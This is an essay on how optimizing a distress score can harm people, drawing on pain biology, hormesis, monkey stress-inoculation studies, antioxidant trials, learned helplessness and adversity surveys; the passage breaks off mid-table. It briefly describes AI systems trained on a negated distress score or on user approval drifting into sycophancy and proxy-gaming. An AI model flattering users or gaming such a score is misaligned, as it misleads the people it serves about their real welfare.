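# Why minimizing a measure of distress can harm the people it is meant to protect

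## What a distress score measures, and how stress can help or harm

A distress score is any number that people treat as a measure of how bad someone feels. Examples include a patient's pain rating from 0 to 10, a clinician's rating of how anxious a patient seems, and a computer's estimate of a user's mood from the words the user types. Doctors, institutions and software developers rely on such scores because they are quick to collect and because someone who feels terrible usually needs help. Relying on them becomes a problem when a helper's pay, reputation or training depends on lowering the score.

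Suppose a man with a toothache rates his pain at 8, and a helper earns a bonus if he rates it at 3 by evening. The helper can remove the cause by finding a dentist to drain the abscess, or suppress the response with a strong painkiller that dulls the ache while the infection continues. It is easier to avoid the situation by having the man eat soup and chew on the other side. The helper can also change the report by remarking that most people would call this pain a 3 until the man does too. Each method earns the bonus, but only removing the cause reliably leaves him better off. The others sometimes help, as a painkiller does while he waits for the dentist, but that depends on what happens to the tooth, which the rating doesn't measure.

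Psychologists call unpleasant feelings such as pain, fear, sadness or frustration negative affect. A distress score is a proxy for negative affect, meaning a measurable quantity used in place of the thing people care about. Often the score also stands in for the person's welfare, which is how well their life goes over time. The score can therefore mislead in two ways. Changing the report makes the rating differ from the feeling. Suppressing the response or avoiding the situation does make the man feel better, but it can still harm him because feeling better doesn't always improve his welfare.

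How much those two can differ depends on what welfare is, which philosophers dispute. Hedonists hold that unpleasant feeling is the only thing bad for a person in itself, so a painful hour is worth having only if it prevents worse hours or leads to better ones. Desire theorists hold that a life goes well when the person gets what they want, so pain is bad to the extent that the person wants to be rid of it. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them, and they usually count suffering as one bad among several. The problem with the toothache arises on all three views, because even hedonists count feelings over a whole life, while the rating covers only one evening.

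The same problem arises in software. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program tries actions, receives a number after each, and shifts towards the actions that brought higher numbers. This number is called the reward signal. A developer who wants calmer users can create one by putting a minus sign in front of a distress score, so that lower distress produces a higher reward.

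Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it a target. Pressure to move the number favours any method that moves it, including methods unrelated to what the number used to track.

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter users beyond what the facts support. It can arise when developers train a system on users' approval, since people often prefer agreement to correction.

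### What unpleasant feeling is for

Lowering negative affect can do harm even when reports of it are accurate, because negative affect is useful. Cox, Reimann and colleagues (2006), in *An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain*, explain that pain gets an animal out of a dangerous place, makes it rest a broken limb while new bone forms, and teaches it which situations lead to injury. Fear serves similar purposes before any injury has happened. Frustration can be a sign that an approach is failing and that it is time to try another.

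Learning from pain matters most over a lifetime, because it changes what the animal does next time. Brains also learn from good surprises. *Predictive regulation and human design* (Sterling, 2018) describes how certain neurons release a pulse of dopamine when a result turns out better than predicted, which encourages the animal to repeat what it did. Pain discourages the animal from repeating what it did. A person who never feels pain has to learn by reasoning, or from other people's warnings, what others learn in a second by burning a hand.

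It is much less clear how far this account applies beyond pain and ordinary fear. In *Adaptive signal theory*, Suncire-Nerison (2026) extends it to panic, depressive withdrawal and dissociation, and argues that treating only the symptoms may leave the underlying detection of threat unchanged. Suncire-Nerison, a clinical social worker, presents these ideas as hypotheses, offers no new data, and excludes bipolar and schizophrenia spectrum conditions. The hypotheses are reasonable to test, but they don't justify withholding treatment from a depressed patient on the theory that the depression is useful.

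And a great deal of distress plainly is useless on the occasion when it occurs. People panic in supermarkets. They lie awake over a letter that turns out to be a reminder from the library. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, shows why a well-designed alarm would behave like this. An animal hears a noise that might be a lion. Running away has a small cost, C_R. Staying put when there is a lion has a large one, C_D. Let p be the probability that a lion made the noise. If running gives complete protection, the animal does best to run whenever

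p > C_R / C_D.

In Nesse's example, running away burns 100 calories and a lion attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, so an animal should run from any noise that has more than a 1 per cent chance of coming from a lion. At that threshold, 99 flights in 100 are false alarms, even in a healthy animal.

Suppose a helper switches off the alarm, and the animal then hears a hundred noises, each with a 2 per cent chance of coming from a lion. Running every time would use 10,000 calories. With the alarm off, the animal never runs, so on average it loses nothing on 98 of the noises and a total of 20,000 calories on the other two. Anyone reviewing the cases one at a time would conclude that switching off the alarm was right 98 times out of 100, even though it doubled the total calories lost. A helper can relieve needless distress in nearly every case and still do net harm, if the rare exceptions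 are bad enough.

Nesse's own conclusion supports treating symptoms at least as much as leaving them alone. Fever, cough, vomiting and anxiety are often more intense than the situation calls for, which helps explain why doctors can so often relieve them with drugs without doing harm. Occasionally, though, the harm is severe. A patient whose cough is suppressed too thoroughly after surgery can get pneumonia. The better an alarm system can distinguish a lion from the wind, the fewer false alarms it needs for the same safety. Similarly, a doctor who has examined the patient and knows that no danger lies behind the symptom can relieve it at little risk. A distress score alone doesn't show whether there is a danger behind the distress.

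However, the lion calculation measures reproductive fitness rather than welfare, and natural selection can favor traits that cause a lot of misery if they lead to a few more surviving offspring. An alarm that is perfectly set for fitness may well be too sensitive for a good life. The calculation also holds only if each false alarm does little harm, which is not true for someone who has panic attacks several times a week.

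### People who cannot feel pain

Very few people have a pain score of zero for life. GeneReviews' *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain Overview* estimates that the condition affects about one person in a million, based on fewer than 30 known cases in the United Kingdom. Cox and colleagues began studying it because of a ten-year-old boy who performed in the street, putting knives through his arms and walking on burning coals. He died before his fourteenth birthday, after jumping off the roof of a house.

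The team then studied six children, aged 4 to 14, from three families in northern Pakistan. None had ever felt pain anywhere in the body. They could feel touch, pressure, warmth and tickling, and parents, teachers and doctors considered their intelligence normal. All six had bitten their own lips or tongues in early childhood, and two had lost the front third of the tongue. Most had suffered fractures or bone infections that nobody noticed until the child limped or stopped using a limb. The older children had learned when other people would be in pain, and after football tackles they showed distress they did not feel. The cause was a mutation in a single gene, SCN9A, which disabled a channel that pain-sensing nerves appear to need to fire.

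GeneReviews describes similar harm, which continues into adult life. Infants bite off their fingertips. Almost all older patients have damage to the ankles, hips and lower spine, and doctors who set a fracture are advised to assume that it may not heal. Some of this harm has causes other than the missing pain, because several of the genes involved also disrupt sweating or resistance to infection. The SCN9A families give clearer evidence of the effect of missing pain, because the children were otherwise healthy.

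Sources differ on whether the condition shortens life. Cox and colleagues knew of no increase in early deaths in the families they studied, while *A novel SCN9A splicing mutation in a compound heterozygous girl* (2018) lists accumulated injuries among the causes of affected children's reduced life expectancy. With so few patients, both statements could be fair.

These cases support only the claim that a total absence of pain from birth is dangerous. They are not evidence against lowering a pain score from 8 to 3, and Cox and colleagues end by proposing drugs that would block the same channel as potentially safer painkillers. The cases also don't show what a life without fear or grief would be like. *Clinical features for diagnosis and management of patients with PRDM12 congenital insensitivity to pain* (2016) describes five people with another genetic form of the condition who felt the full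 normal range of emotions, including painful ones.

### Stressors, responses and feelings

Pain and fear belong to a wider family of reactions that biologists study as stress. The word is confusing because people use it for at least three things. Angelier, Costantini and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Stress Build Strength?*, distinguish two of them, the stressor and the stress response. A stressor is a challenge, from outside the body or inside it, that could upset the body's internal balance. The stress response is how the animal reacts, in its body and its behavior. Its hormones rise, its heart speeds up, and it flees or hides. The third meaning is felt distress, the unpleasant feeling that may or may not accompany this response, and it is the only one of the three that a distress score is supposed to measure.

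Stressors, feelings of distress and the body's stress response often don't match. A child with SCN9A mutations who breaks an ankle has met a serious stressor but feels no pain. In *Protective and Damaging Effects of Stress Mediators*, McEwen (1998) describes how most people who have to give a speech release extra cortisol, a hormone that the adrenal glands secrete under stress. After they have given enough speeches, the rise disappears even though they still face an audience, but in about one person in ten it never does. Worry can also raise cortisol before anything has happened. Some people report little distress while their bodies show plenty of strain, and for them a low score is misleading.

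### Stress that does some good

In the 1970s, the endocrinologist Hans Selye, whose work founded stress research, named beneficial stress "eustress", from the Greek for "good". Researchers have argued about the definition ever since. According to *Establishing a Comprehensive Hierarchical construct of Eustress (CHE)* (2024), Selye thought of stress as one general bodily reaction that could end in adaptation (eustress) or maladaptation (distress). The psychologists Richard Lazarus and Susan Folkman instead based the distinction on a person's own judgment. In their model, a demand produces eustress when the person judges that they have the resources to meet it, and distress when they judge that they don't.

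Later questionnaire research often goes further and defines eustress as a pleasant state. *Development and Validation of a Short Measure of Emotional, Physical, and Behavioral Markers of Eustress and Distress* (2022) defines it as positive emotional arousal, found at moderate levels of demand. That may suit a questionnaire, but it excludes unpleasant but beneficial stress. If eustress always felt pleasant, lowering distress could never reduce anyone's eustress. It is more useful to define eustress by its result, as stress that benefits the person who undergoes it, however it feels. Under this definition, though, one can often recognise eustress only afterwards.

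Hormesis is a more exact idea, and an older one in toxicology and radiation biology. It is a dose-response pattern in which a low dose of something helps and a high dose harms. Angelier and colleagues report it in microbes, plants and vertebrates; for instance, repeated mild stress in adulthood lengthens the lives of zebra finches. Stress inoculation is a closely related idea, in which brief, manageable stress makes later stress easier to bear. Researchers mostly apply that term to early life, whereas hormesis can occur at any age.

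Both ideas lead to the same graph, an upside-down U, with the amount of stress on the horizontal axis and health or performance on the vertical axis. The curve starts at the level of someone with no exposure, rises to a peak at a moderate dose, then falls past its starting level and continues down. Fricchione (2023), in *Mind body medicine*, puts the peak of a typical response about 30 to 60 per cent above the level of unexposed controls, a real but limited gain. On this account, people to the left of the peak have met too few manageable challenges to develop coping skills, and they recover slowly from difficulties. People far to the right have more stress than their resources can absorb, and they become prone to depression and other illness.

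If the curve is right, taking stress away helps people who are to the right of the peak and harms people who are to the left. A distress score does not show which side someone is on, because a beginner struggling usefully with a hard task and a worker close to collapse may both say they feel awful.

There are still reasons to be wary of the curve. A review of research on work performance found that fewer than 5 per cent of papers supported it, while nearly half found that performance simply got worse as stress increased. Angelier and colleagues also emphasize that the curve's shape and position vary with the species, the individual's genes and history, and the timing, duration and predictability of the stressor. Because the peak can be almost anywhere, the curve is hard to refute and gives very little guidance to someone deciding whether to help a particular person.

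### When the stress response itself does the damage

The biological explanation for the right-hand side of the curve starts with allostasis, a term Sterling and Eyer (1988) coined in *Allostasis* for the way the body adjusts its own settings to meet the demands it expects. Homeostasis, by contrast, is the textbook picture in which the body holds each quantity near a fixed point and corrects any drift, much as a thermostat does.

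Peter Sterling explains the idea in the opening chapter of Schulkin (2004), *Allostasis, Homeostasis, and the Costs of Physiological Adaptation*, using a healthy man's blood pressure over 24 hours. It stayed around 110/70 for a while, fell to 80/50 as he dozed in a lecture, rose to 150/70 when someone jabbed him with a pin, reached 170/90 during sex and fell to about 70/40 in sleep. None of these readings was an error. On this view, an unusual value responds to a prediction, and forcing it back to normal does not remove whatever caused the prediction.

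Sterling's best illustration is a diabetic girl who had 23 emergency hospital admissions in two years. Beta-blockers, which blunt the effects of adrenaline, had not helped. Therapists then got her parents to argue with each other directly instead of through her, and the relapses stopped, apparently because the cause of her stress was gone. But this is one child, with no comparison, and the family quarrel may not have been the only cause. Sterling's broader complaint, that drugs for common high blood pressure do not work particularly well, is harder to accept, because large trials have found that such drugs prevent strokes. Suppressing a response can be the right treatment when the response itself is doing the damage and nobody can remove the cause.

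That damage is called allostatic load. McEwen and Stellar (1993), in *Stress and the individual. Mechanisms leading to disease*, defined it as the wear on the body from chronic exposure to heightened or fluctuating nerve and hormone responses, when a person keeps meeting challenges that they find particularly stressful. A healthy response switches on when a challenge arrives and switches off when it has passed. McEwen describes four ways this can fail. The stress may come too often. A person may never get used to a stressor that most people get used to, like the speakers whose cortisol rises every time. The response may fail to switch off, as in some people whose blood pressure stays up for hours after a stressful arithmetic test. Or one system may respond too weakly, so that others overreact, as when cortisol fails to rise and the inflammation it normally restrains becomes excessive.

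In that weak-response pattern, a low stress reading is part of the illness, which should worry anyone who hopes to protect people by lowering a single reading. The other patterns explain why duration and recovery matter as much as the size of the dose. Angelier and colleagues describe stress as harmful when it is too intense, too prolonged, or repeated without enough recovery in between, so a stressor that is beneficial once a week may be harmful if it occurs every day.

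Control also matters. McEwen cites research that linked little control over work to a higher risk of coronary heart disease, and heavy demands combined with little control to raised blood pressure at home after work. People with little control at work also tend to be poorer, so some of the link may have other causes, but it fits the rest of the biology. Two nurses may give the same distress score after the same terrible shift, but the one who has to be back on the ward at six is in much more danger than the one who can swap tomorrow's shift and sleep.

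## Two experiments in which mild stress brought a benefit: young monkeys and exercise

If a night's sleep and some control over the next shift can protect a nurse, then brief stress with plenty of recovery may do little harm and might even do some good. Observational studies can't settle this, because people who have had little stress in their lives differ from those who have had a lot in income, health and much else. Experimenters can avoid this problem by deciding who is exposed to the stressor, or who gets something that blocks the response to it. In one well-known experiment, researchers frightened young monkeys for an hour a week. In another, men in exercise training took vitamin pills meant to block a chemical stress inside their muscles.

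### Ten hours away from the group

In *Prospective investigation of stress inoculation in young monkeys*, Parker, Buckmaster and colleagues (2004) studied 20 squirrel monkeys, a small South American species that lives in groups. When the monkeys were 17 weeks old, 11 of them began ten weekly separations from their groups, each lasting an hour. The other nine stayed with their groups undisturbed. For each session, the experimenters put one monkey in a cage with toys, where it could see, hear and smell unfamiliar monkeys but could not touch them.

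Lyons and Parker (2007) report in *Stress Inoculation-Induced Indications of Resilience in Monkeys* that monkeys separated from their group made repeated distress calls, moved about in agitation and had a sharp rise in cortisol. Their behavior and cortisol returned to normal soon after they rejoined the group, and they then had a week to recover. The experimenters chose an age at which young squirrel monkeys are starting to leave their mothers to explore and play.

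About two months after the last separation, each young monkey spent 30 minutes a day for five days in an unfamiliar cage with its mother, food and objects. On the first day, the two groups behaved similarly. Over the following days, the previously separated monkeys clung to their mothers less, handled the objects more and ate more. Their stress hormone levels were lower both before and after the test. At 50 weeks, they also explored and played more in a wire box attached to the home cage.

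At a year and a half, the same monkeys took a test of self-control. The experimenters put a treat in a clear plastic box with one open side. For seven days the opening faced the monkey, which got used to reaching straight in. Then, on some trials, the experimenters turned the opening to the side, so the monkey had to resist reaching straight for the visible treat and reach around instead. Monkeys with damage to the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain, do badly at this. All 11 previously separated monkeys eventually got every side-facing trial right, but fewer than half of the other nine did. The two groups did equally well when the opening faced them, so the difference was specific to self-control.

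The previously separated monkeys might have seemed bolder only because they were less frightened. To check, the team tested the monkeys again at two and a half years, after giving them time to get used to a compartment they could enter or ignore. Cortisol did not rise during this test. The previously separated monkeys still went in sooner and more often, and they preferred a new object to a familiar one. Lyons and Parker interpret this as curiosity, because the test produced no sign of fear that the earlier separations could have reduced.

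These positive results are weaker evidence than results from several separate experiments would be, because the same 20 animals took all the tests. A monkey that explored a lot at nine months also tended to explore a lot at two and a half years, so a few unusually bold monkeys in the separated group could have skewed every result. *Potential resilience treatments for orangutans (Pongo spp.)*, a review of ways to prepare rescued apes for release, calls the wider evidence for brief separations strong but warns against generalizing from the monkey studies, because a single research team ran them all and reused some of the animals.

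### Was it the stress or the mothers?

Maternal care was another possible explanation. Rat pups that experimenters briefly remove from the nest also grow up calmer, apparently because their mothers lick and groom them more for weeks after they return. Pups whose mothers lick them a lot anyway grow up equally calm without any separation. If the same is true of squirrel monkeys, the benefit came from their mothers' affection and the distress was unnecessary.

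Parker, Lyons and their colleagues tested this in 2006 with 30 young monkeys in three conditions. Some left the group alone for an hour a week, as before, some left with their mothers, and the rest stayed. Leaving with the mother still upset the young monkey and raised its cortisol, but afterward the mother was busy re-establishing herself in the group, and these monkeys got less care at home than the monkeys in either other condition. If extra mothering produced the benefit, these monkeys should have gained nothing.

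They benefited as much as the monkeys separated alone. Both groups had a smaller cortisol response to an unfamiliar cage than the undisturbed monkeys did. The monkeys separated alone did not receive any lasting increase in care.

In a second test, some mothers had to search much harder for food for 12 weeks, so they spent more time foraging and stopped carrying their young earlier. Their offspring had bouts of raised cortisol but grew normally. At about eight years old, the middle of a squirrel monkey's adult life, the males from these families were restrained for 30 minutes. Their levels of ACTH, the pituitary hormone that triggers the release of cortisol, rose less than those of males from families with easy food. This comparison had six or seven males in each group.

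Both results favor exposure to stress over mothering as the explanation, but they do not show that mothering is unimportant. Every monkey in these studies had formed a secure bond with its mother before the stress began, and Lyons and Parker think some minimum of care is probably necessary for the effect to appear.

### More stress, and a drug to dull it

In *Nonlinear relationship between early life stress exposure and subsequent resilience in monkeys*, Parker, Buckmaster and colleagues (2019) used 62 monkeys to test whether more exposure to stress brings more benefit, and whether exposure can help without frightening the monkey.

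The groups of monkeys differed in how many stressors they faced. Undisturbed monkeys had none, monkeys that left the group with their mothers had one, and monkeys that left alone had two. Another set had three because they were given an injection before leaving alone. Half of that set received an inactive injection, and half received alprazolam, an anti-anxiety drug sold as Xanax, at a dose that had reduced both distress behavior and stress hormones during separations in other monkeys.

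Ten weeks after the last session, the monkeys exposed to one or two stressors were less anxious in an unfamiliar cage than the undisturbed monkeys, while those exposed to three hardly differed from the undisturbed. Anxiety fell and then rose again as the number of stressors increased, so the benefit followed an upside-down U. A curve fitted the data well (p = 0.001), and a straight line fitted poorly (p = 0.094). Taken at face value, these results mean that one injection a week cancelled most of the benefit, so the helpful range must be narrow.

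All the monkeys with three stressors came from a later cohort than all the monkeys with one or two, so some other difference between the cohorts could have produced part of the curve. The undisturbed monkeys from the two cohorts did not differ, which makes this less likely. The number of stressors is also a crude measure of dose, because nobody showed that an injection is as stressful as being separated from one's mother for an hour.

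The drug result matters more for anyone who wants to relieve distress, because the experiment directly tested suppressing the response while leaving the stressor in place. The team expected alprazolam to abolish the benefit, on the theory that a monkey has to feel fear to learn to manage it. The drugged monkeys ended up no better off than undisturbed ones, but on nearly every measure the same was true of the monkeys given an inactive injection, so there was hardly any benefit for the drug to abolish. The one exception was the last day of testing, when the monkeys given the inactive injection explored more than the undisturbed ones and the drugged monkeys did not. Parker and colleagues found no support for the idea that the drug disrupts later resilience. A fairer test would give the drug to monkeys with only one other stressor, as they suggest.

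### What a caretaker who counted distress calls would have chosen

A caretaker at the same laboratory who earned a bonus for keeping distress calls to a minimum between weeks 17 and 27 would leave the monkeys undisturbed. This would avoid ten hours of calling per animal, and nothing that happened before week 27 would suggest it was a mistake. The stressed monkeys' lower cortisol appeared two months later, and their better self-control about a year after that.

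A longer bonus period might change the answer. In earlier groups of monkeys, those with a history of brief separations called less when their mothers were removed at weaning. Nobody has added up distress calls over a whole lifetime, but the separated monkeys may make fewer. If so, a patient caretaker would choose the separations to improve the same score.

Calls are also a poor guide to a monkey's internal state, and waiting longer would not fix that. *Behavioral, but not physiological, adaptation to repeated separation* (1983) reports six one-hour separations of infant squirrel monkeys. The infants called less each time, yet they stayed just as agitated and their cortisol rose just as much. Hennessy (1986), in *Multiple, Brief Maternal Separations in the Squirrel Monkey*, removed the mother for two hours on 80 occasions over 19 weeks. The infants had stopped calling by the 14th separation.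 Their cortisol response had shrunk by the 28th, but it never went away. Hennessy and Kaplan (1982), in *Influence of the Maternal Surrogate on Pituitary–Adrenal Activity and Behavior*, found the same mismatch within a single session. The longer an infant spent alone in a strange room, the higher its cortisol rose, while its protests stayed about the same.

A caretaker who judges by counting calls can make two opposite mistakes. The caretaker would rule out ten separations that probably help, and if separations happened anyway, would consider the 80 a success because the infants grew quiet. When Hennessy separated those infants once more at 35 weeks, they called less than infants with no history of separation but had an equally large cortisol response. The 80 separations had reduced their calling without giving them any hormonal protection that this test could detect. Hennessy's infants were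 younger at the start and had about four separations a week instead of one, and either difference might explain why they did not benefit.

Less clinging and a smaller hormone response are signs of coping, but they don't show that the ten separations improved the monkeys' welfare. The closest to direct evidence on welfare comes from adults. Lee, Buckmaster and colleagues (2014), in *Coping and glucocorticoid receptor regulation by stress inoculation*, exposed females to intermittent mild stress and then measured how strongly they preferred sugary water, a common test of whether an animal can still enjoy things. Social separation normally reduces that preference, but it did not in the monkeys that had already experienced the mild stress.

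The choice of comparison group may also exaggerate the benefit. In the wild, squirrel monkey mothers regularly leave newly weaned young behind while they forage. A monkey that spends its whole youth in an undisturbed laboratory group is unusually sheltered, so the experiment may have restored a normal amount of stress more than it added extra stress. Even then, the result is evidence against the call-counting caretaker's approach, which would have removed even the normal amount. But it gives no reason to add hardship to lives that already contain plenty. Surveys of people's lifetime adversity are a better source of evidence about such lives.

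### Vitamin pills and exercise

The other experiment, on exercise, concerns a stress that nobody can feel. Researchers know a good deal about how this stress produces the benefit.

When a muscle works hard, it produces more reactive oxygen species, small molecules such as superoxide and hydrogen peroxide that react readily with whatever is nearby. Some leak from the mitochondria, the parts of the cell that turn fuel into usable energy, and enzymes make others. In large amounts they damage DNA, proteins and fats, a state called oxidative stress. In short bursts they also act as a signal. They alter certain proteins in the cell, and those changes switch on genes for enzymes that break reactive oxygen species down. Some of the same changes lead the muscle to build more mitochondria. After weeks of training, the muscle has stronger defences and responds better to insulin, the hormone that makes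 tissues take up sugar from the blood.

*From frailty to resilience* (Cosarderelioglu, Walston and Abadir, 2025) therefore describes moderate exercise as a hormetic stressor. Angelier and colleagues review experiments that found a similar chain in roundworms. Mild challenges increased the signal from the worms' mitochondria. The signal activated a gene switch called SKN-1, and the worms developed better antioxidant defences and in some cases lived longer. Mammals have a closely related switch.

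Vitamins C and E are antioxidants, which neutralize reactive oxygen species. If those molecules are only waste, vitamin pills should help someone who exercises. If the molecules also signal the body to adapt to exercise, the pills should cancel part of the benefit.

Michael Ristow and colleagues tested this in *Antioxidants prevent health-promoting effects of physical exercise in humans* (2009). They put 39 healthy young men, about half of them already trained, through four weeks of exercise. Some took 1,000 milligrams of vitamin C and 400 international units of vitamin E a day, far more than anyone needs to avoid a deficiency. To measure insulin sensitivity, the researchers ran insulin into a vein at a steady rate and recorded how much sugar they had to add to keep each man's blood sugar steady. Needing more sugar meant that his tissues were responding better to insulin. Insulin sensitivity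 improved only in the men who took no vitamins, trained and untrained alike. Muscle samples fit the explanation, since the genes for the body's own protective enzymes became more active after training only in those men.

Later trials found less harm from the vitamins. Christina Yfanti and colleagues (2011) trained 21 young men on bicycles for 12 weeks, three times as long as in the earlier trial, with half the vitamin C and the same amount of vitamin E. Insulin sensitivity improved about equally with and without the pills. Gøran Paulsen and colleagues (2014) gave 54 men and women 11 weeks of endurance training. A protein that indicates growth in mitochondria rose only in the placebo group, which supports the idea that the vitamins interfere with the signal. But both groups increased their maximum oxygen uptake by about 8 per cent and improved by similar amounts in a running test. Tom Clifford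 and colleagues (2020) pooled the randomized trials and found no clear effect of the vitamins on gains in aerobic fitness, endurance or strength.

Few of these trials measured insulin sensitivity, so the pooled result does not directly refute Ristow's finding. Yfanti's trial comes closest to doing so. Together, the trials suggest that large doses of antioxidants can weaken some of the muscle's molecular responses to training, and that the loss in health or fitness is small, absent, or limited to conditions nobody has identified. The body often has several routes to the same adaptation, so blocking one may leave the others working.

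Oxidative stress is a signal in the body, not a feeling, and the vitamins were not meant to make the training more pleasant. The experiment shows a mechanism by which suppressing a response can remove the adaptation it would have produced, but it provides no evidence about negative affect. Arguing that fear or sadness works the same way requires evidence about fear or sadness. The closest thing to such evidence in the monkey studies is the alprazolam trial, which was inconclusive.

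### The same shocks with and without control

Finding the right dose of stress may not matter most, although an upside-down U curve suggests that it does. In experiments on electric shock, the same dose produced opposite results.

In *Failure to escape traumatic shock* (1967), Martin Seligman and Steven Maier placed dogs in harnesses and gave them a series of shocks. Eight dogs could end each shock by pressing a panel with their heads. Another eight received shocks of the same strength, number and length but could do nothing to end them. A day later, each dog went into a box where it could escape further shocks by jumping a low barrier. Six of the eight dogs without control failed on nearly every trial, and many sat and took the shock. None of the dogs that had been able to end the earlier shocks failed this way, and on average they escaped about as quickly as dogs that had not been shocked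 before.

The two psychologists called this learned helplessness, because they thought the dogs had learned that their actions were useless. In *Learned helplessness at fifty* (2016), Maier and Seligman largely reversed that explanation. Work on rats had persuaded them that passivity is an unlearned reaction to prolonged shock, and that an animal that can end the shocks learns that it has control. In their account, part of the prefrontal cortex detects this control and quiets a cluster of brainstem cells that would otherwise produce passivity. In a key experiment, José Amat and colleagues (2005) temporarily silenced that part of the cortex while rats ended shocks by turning a wheel. The rats still turned the wheel well, but afterwards they behaved as if they had never had control.

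Control over one stressor can also protect an animal from the effects of later ones. Amat and colleagues found in 2006 that rats previously given shocks they could escape did not become passive after shocks they could not escape. This is a strict form of stress inoculation. Both this work and the monkey findings point to the prefrontal cortex, the region the plastic box test was designed to probe.

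Control doesn't explain everything, because the monkeys had none. Their calls could not end a separation before the hour was up. Cosarderelioglu and colleagues also mention rats that were protected from the effects of severe shock by earlier mild restraint, and restraint is about as uncontrollable as a stressor can be. Control may be less necessary when stress is mild or predictable. Lyons and Parker compare two sets of studies on bonnet macaques in which mothers had to work for food. The young developed normally when the work was consistently hard, but their emotional development suffered when it switched unpredictably between easy and hard.

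To judge whether a hardship is likely to do lasting damage, a helper needs to ask whether the person can do anything about it, as with the two nurses who gave the same score after the same shift. The macaque studies suggest also asking whether the hardship is predictable, for instance whether the person knows when it will stop.

### Is hormesis a general rule?

The results from the monkeys, the muscles and the worms may not all be instances of hormesis, the proposed law that a low dose of any stressor helps and a high dose harms. Toxicologists have disputed for decades how widely it applies, partly because companies that emit small amounts of a poison could spend less on cleanup if those amounts were good for people. Some people now want to build the same curve into the reward signals of AI systems.

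Edward Calabrese, a toxicologist at the University of Massachusetts, is a leading proponent of the view that hormesis is general. He and Linda Baldwin searched more than 20,000 toxicology articles for experiments with enough low doses to reveal a hormetic curve. They reported in 2001 that only about 1 per cent of the articles qualified. Of the 668 dose-response relationships in those articles, 37 per cent met the pair's criteria for hormesis.

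The qualifying 1 per cent behind that figure may be unrepresentative, since researchers who happen to see a surprising benefit at low doses have a reason to add more low doses and to publish. Even taken at face value, the figure means that most of the curves were not hormetic. Small random differences from the control group can also look like a low-dose benefit, especially when an experiment measures many outcomes and reports the interesting ones.

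Calabrese and his colleagues replied with data that nobody had selected to support their case. The US National Cancer Institute had tested more than 2,000 chemicals on strains of yeast, looking for cancer drugs. In a 2006 analysis of the whole set, yeast given doses too low to be toxic tended to grow slightly more than untreated yeast, whereas a simple threshold model predicts no difference. This is a good answer to the charge of selective reporting but a weaker one to the charge of limited generality, because faster growth isn't obviously a benefit even to yeast, and in human tissue it may be the beginning of a tumour.

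Kristina Thayer and colleagues press that point in *Fundamental flaws of hormesis for public health decisions* (2005). They accept that some dose-response curves change direction, but they object to calling the low-dose part beneficial without knowing the mechanism, and most of all to using it to relax limits on toxic exposure. The second objection holds even if the hormetic curve is real, because people differ in sensitivity and already take in many chemicals from many sources. If a substance did the most good at 1 unit a day, and people were already getting anything from 0 to 5 units in their food and air, a rule that added 1 unit for everyone would help the few people near zero and harm most of the others.

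Defenders of hormesis answer that every rule for setting limits assumes some dose-response curve. Regulators who assume that the effect shrinks in proportion to the dose, all the way to zero, or that there is no effect below a threshold, are also guessing about doses that few experiments have tested. Calabrese adds that hormesis describes the shape of a response, and that whether the response is good for the organism has to be settled case by case. That position is sensible, but if hormesis only means that low and high doses push some measurement in opposite directions, it offers no general reason to expect that a little distress is good for anyone.

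Other biologists do include the benefit in the definition. López-Otín and Kroemer (2024), in *The missing hallmark of health*, list "hormetic regulation" among nine basic features of a healthy organism, and define it as the acquisition of resilience against toxins and other stressors. Each process on the list must be present in lasting health, cause illness when it fails and improve health when strengthened. Cells plainly have repair and defence systems that respond to mild damage, but this does not show that most stressors have a beneficial dose, much less what that dose is. *Seeding Stress Resilience through Inoculation* notes that even researchers who study stress inoculation have not agreed on an animal model, and that they use many different stressors both to inoculate the animals and to test them afterwards.

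In a September 2026 review, Angelier and colleagues conclude that stress can be beneficial under certain conditions. Besides mildness and time to recover, they expect timing to matter, with the largest benefit early in life, while the body's stress systems are still forming. They also think the early hardship should resemble what comes later, a condition the monkey studies did not examine. An animal that has adjusted to scarcity may do well in a poor environment and badly in a rich one. Nobody has yet tested this prediction properly for stress resilience, and the review contains no new data, so it is better read as suggesting what to measure next than as settling the question.

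They also doubt that resilience is a single quantity. An animal may recover quickly in one respect and stay impaired in another, and one that copes well with one stressor may be more vulnerable to a different one. Bold, active rats, for example, cope better than others with going hungry but are more vulnerable to social stress, which can make them lose their place in the group.

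## Lifetime adversity and mental health in a United States national panel

Researchers can't randomly assign people to bereavement or divorce, so most of the evidence on whether hardship toughens people comes from surveys. Researchers count the bad things that have happened to each person, check how that person is doing later, and usually find that people who have had more adversity have worse mental health. In *Whatever Does Not Kill Us*, Seery, Holman and Silver (2010) tested whether people who have had a little adversity might nonetheless do better than people who have had none.

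The study started from the psychologist Richard Dienstbier's theory of toughness, a human counterpart to stress inoculation in young monkeys. Dienstbier proposed that when people cope with a limited stressor and then recover, later stressors seem more manageable to them.

The team used a panel that a survey company had recruited by dialing random telephone numbers across the United States. The company gave internet access to households that had none, so the panel closely resembled the national population. The 2,398 adults in the study reported whether they had ever experienced each of 37 kinds of adverse event, including a parent's death, sexual assault, serious money trouble and floods. The team counted up to four instances of each kind. The median was seven events, and 194 people (8.1 per cent) reported none.

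The data run from 2001 to 2004. For the main analysis, the researchers compared the count of past events with four outcomes in three later surveys, the last of them around September 2004. Global distress covered symptoms of depression, anxiety and bodily complaints in the past week. Functional impairment was how far poor health interfered with work and social life. The other two outcomes were post-traumatic stress symptoms relating to the attacks of September 11, 2001, and life satisfaction. Global distress and post-traumatic stress are distress scores, while life satisfaction is closer to a measure of welfare.

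### Some adversity compared with none

When Seery and colleagues fitted straight lines, more adversity went with worse results on all four outcomes. They then added a squared term, which lets the line bend:

outcome = a + b × adversity + c × adversity²

If b and c have opposite signs, the curve changes direction at some point above zero, as it did for all four outcomes. The table gives the effects in standard deviations. A standard deviation is a typical distance from the average. "High adversity" means one standard deviation above the mean, and about 87 per cent of the panel fell below that level. The last column is calculated from the published coefficients using b²/4c, the distance between a parabola's value at zero and its value at the turning point.

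| Outcome | Straight-line effect | Slope at no adversity | Slope at high adversity | Gap between no adversity and the best point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global distress | 0.17 | −0.23 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| Functional impairment | 0.14 | −0.36 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Post-traumatic stress | 0.09 | −0.35 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
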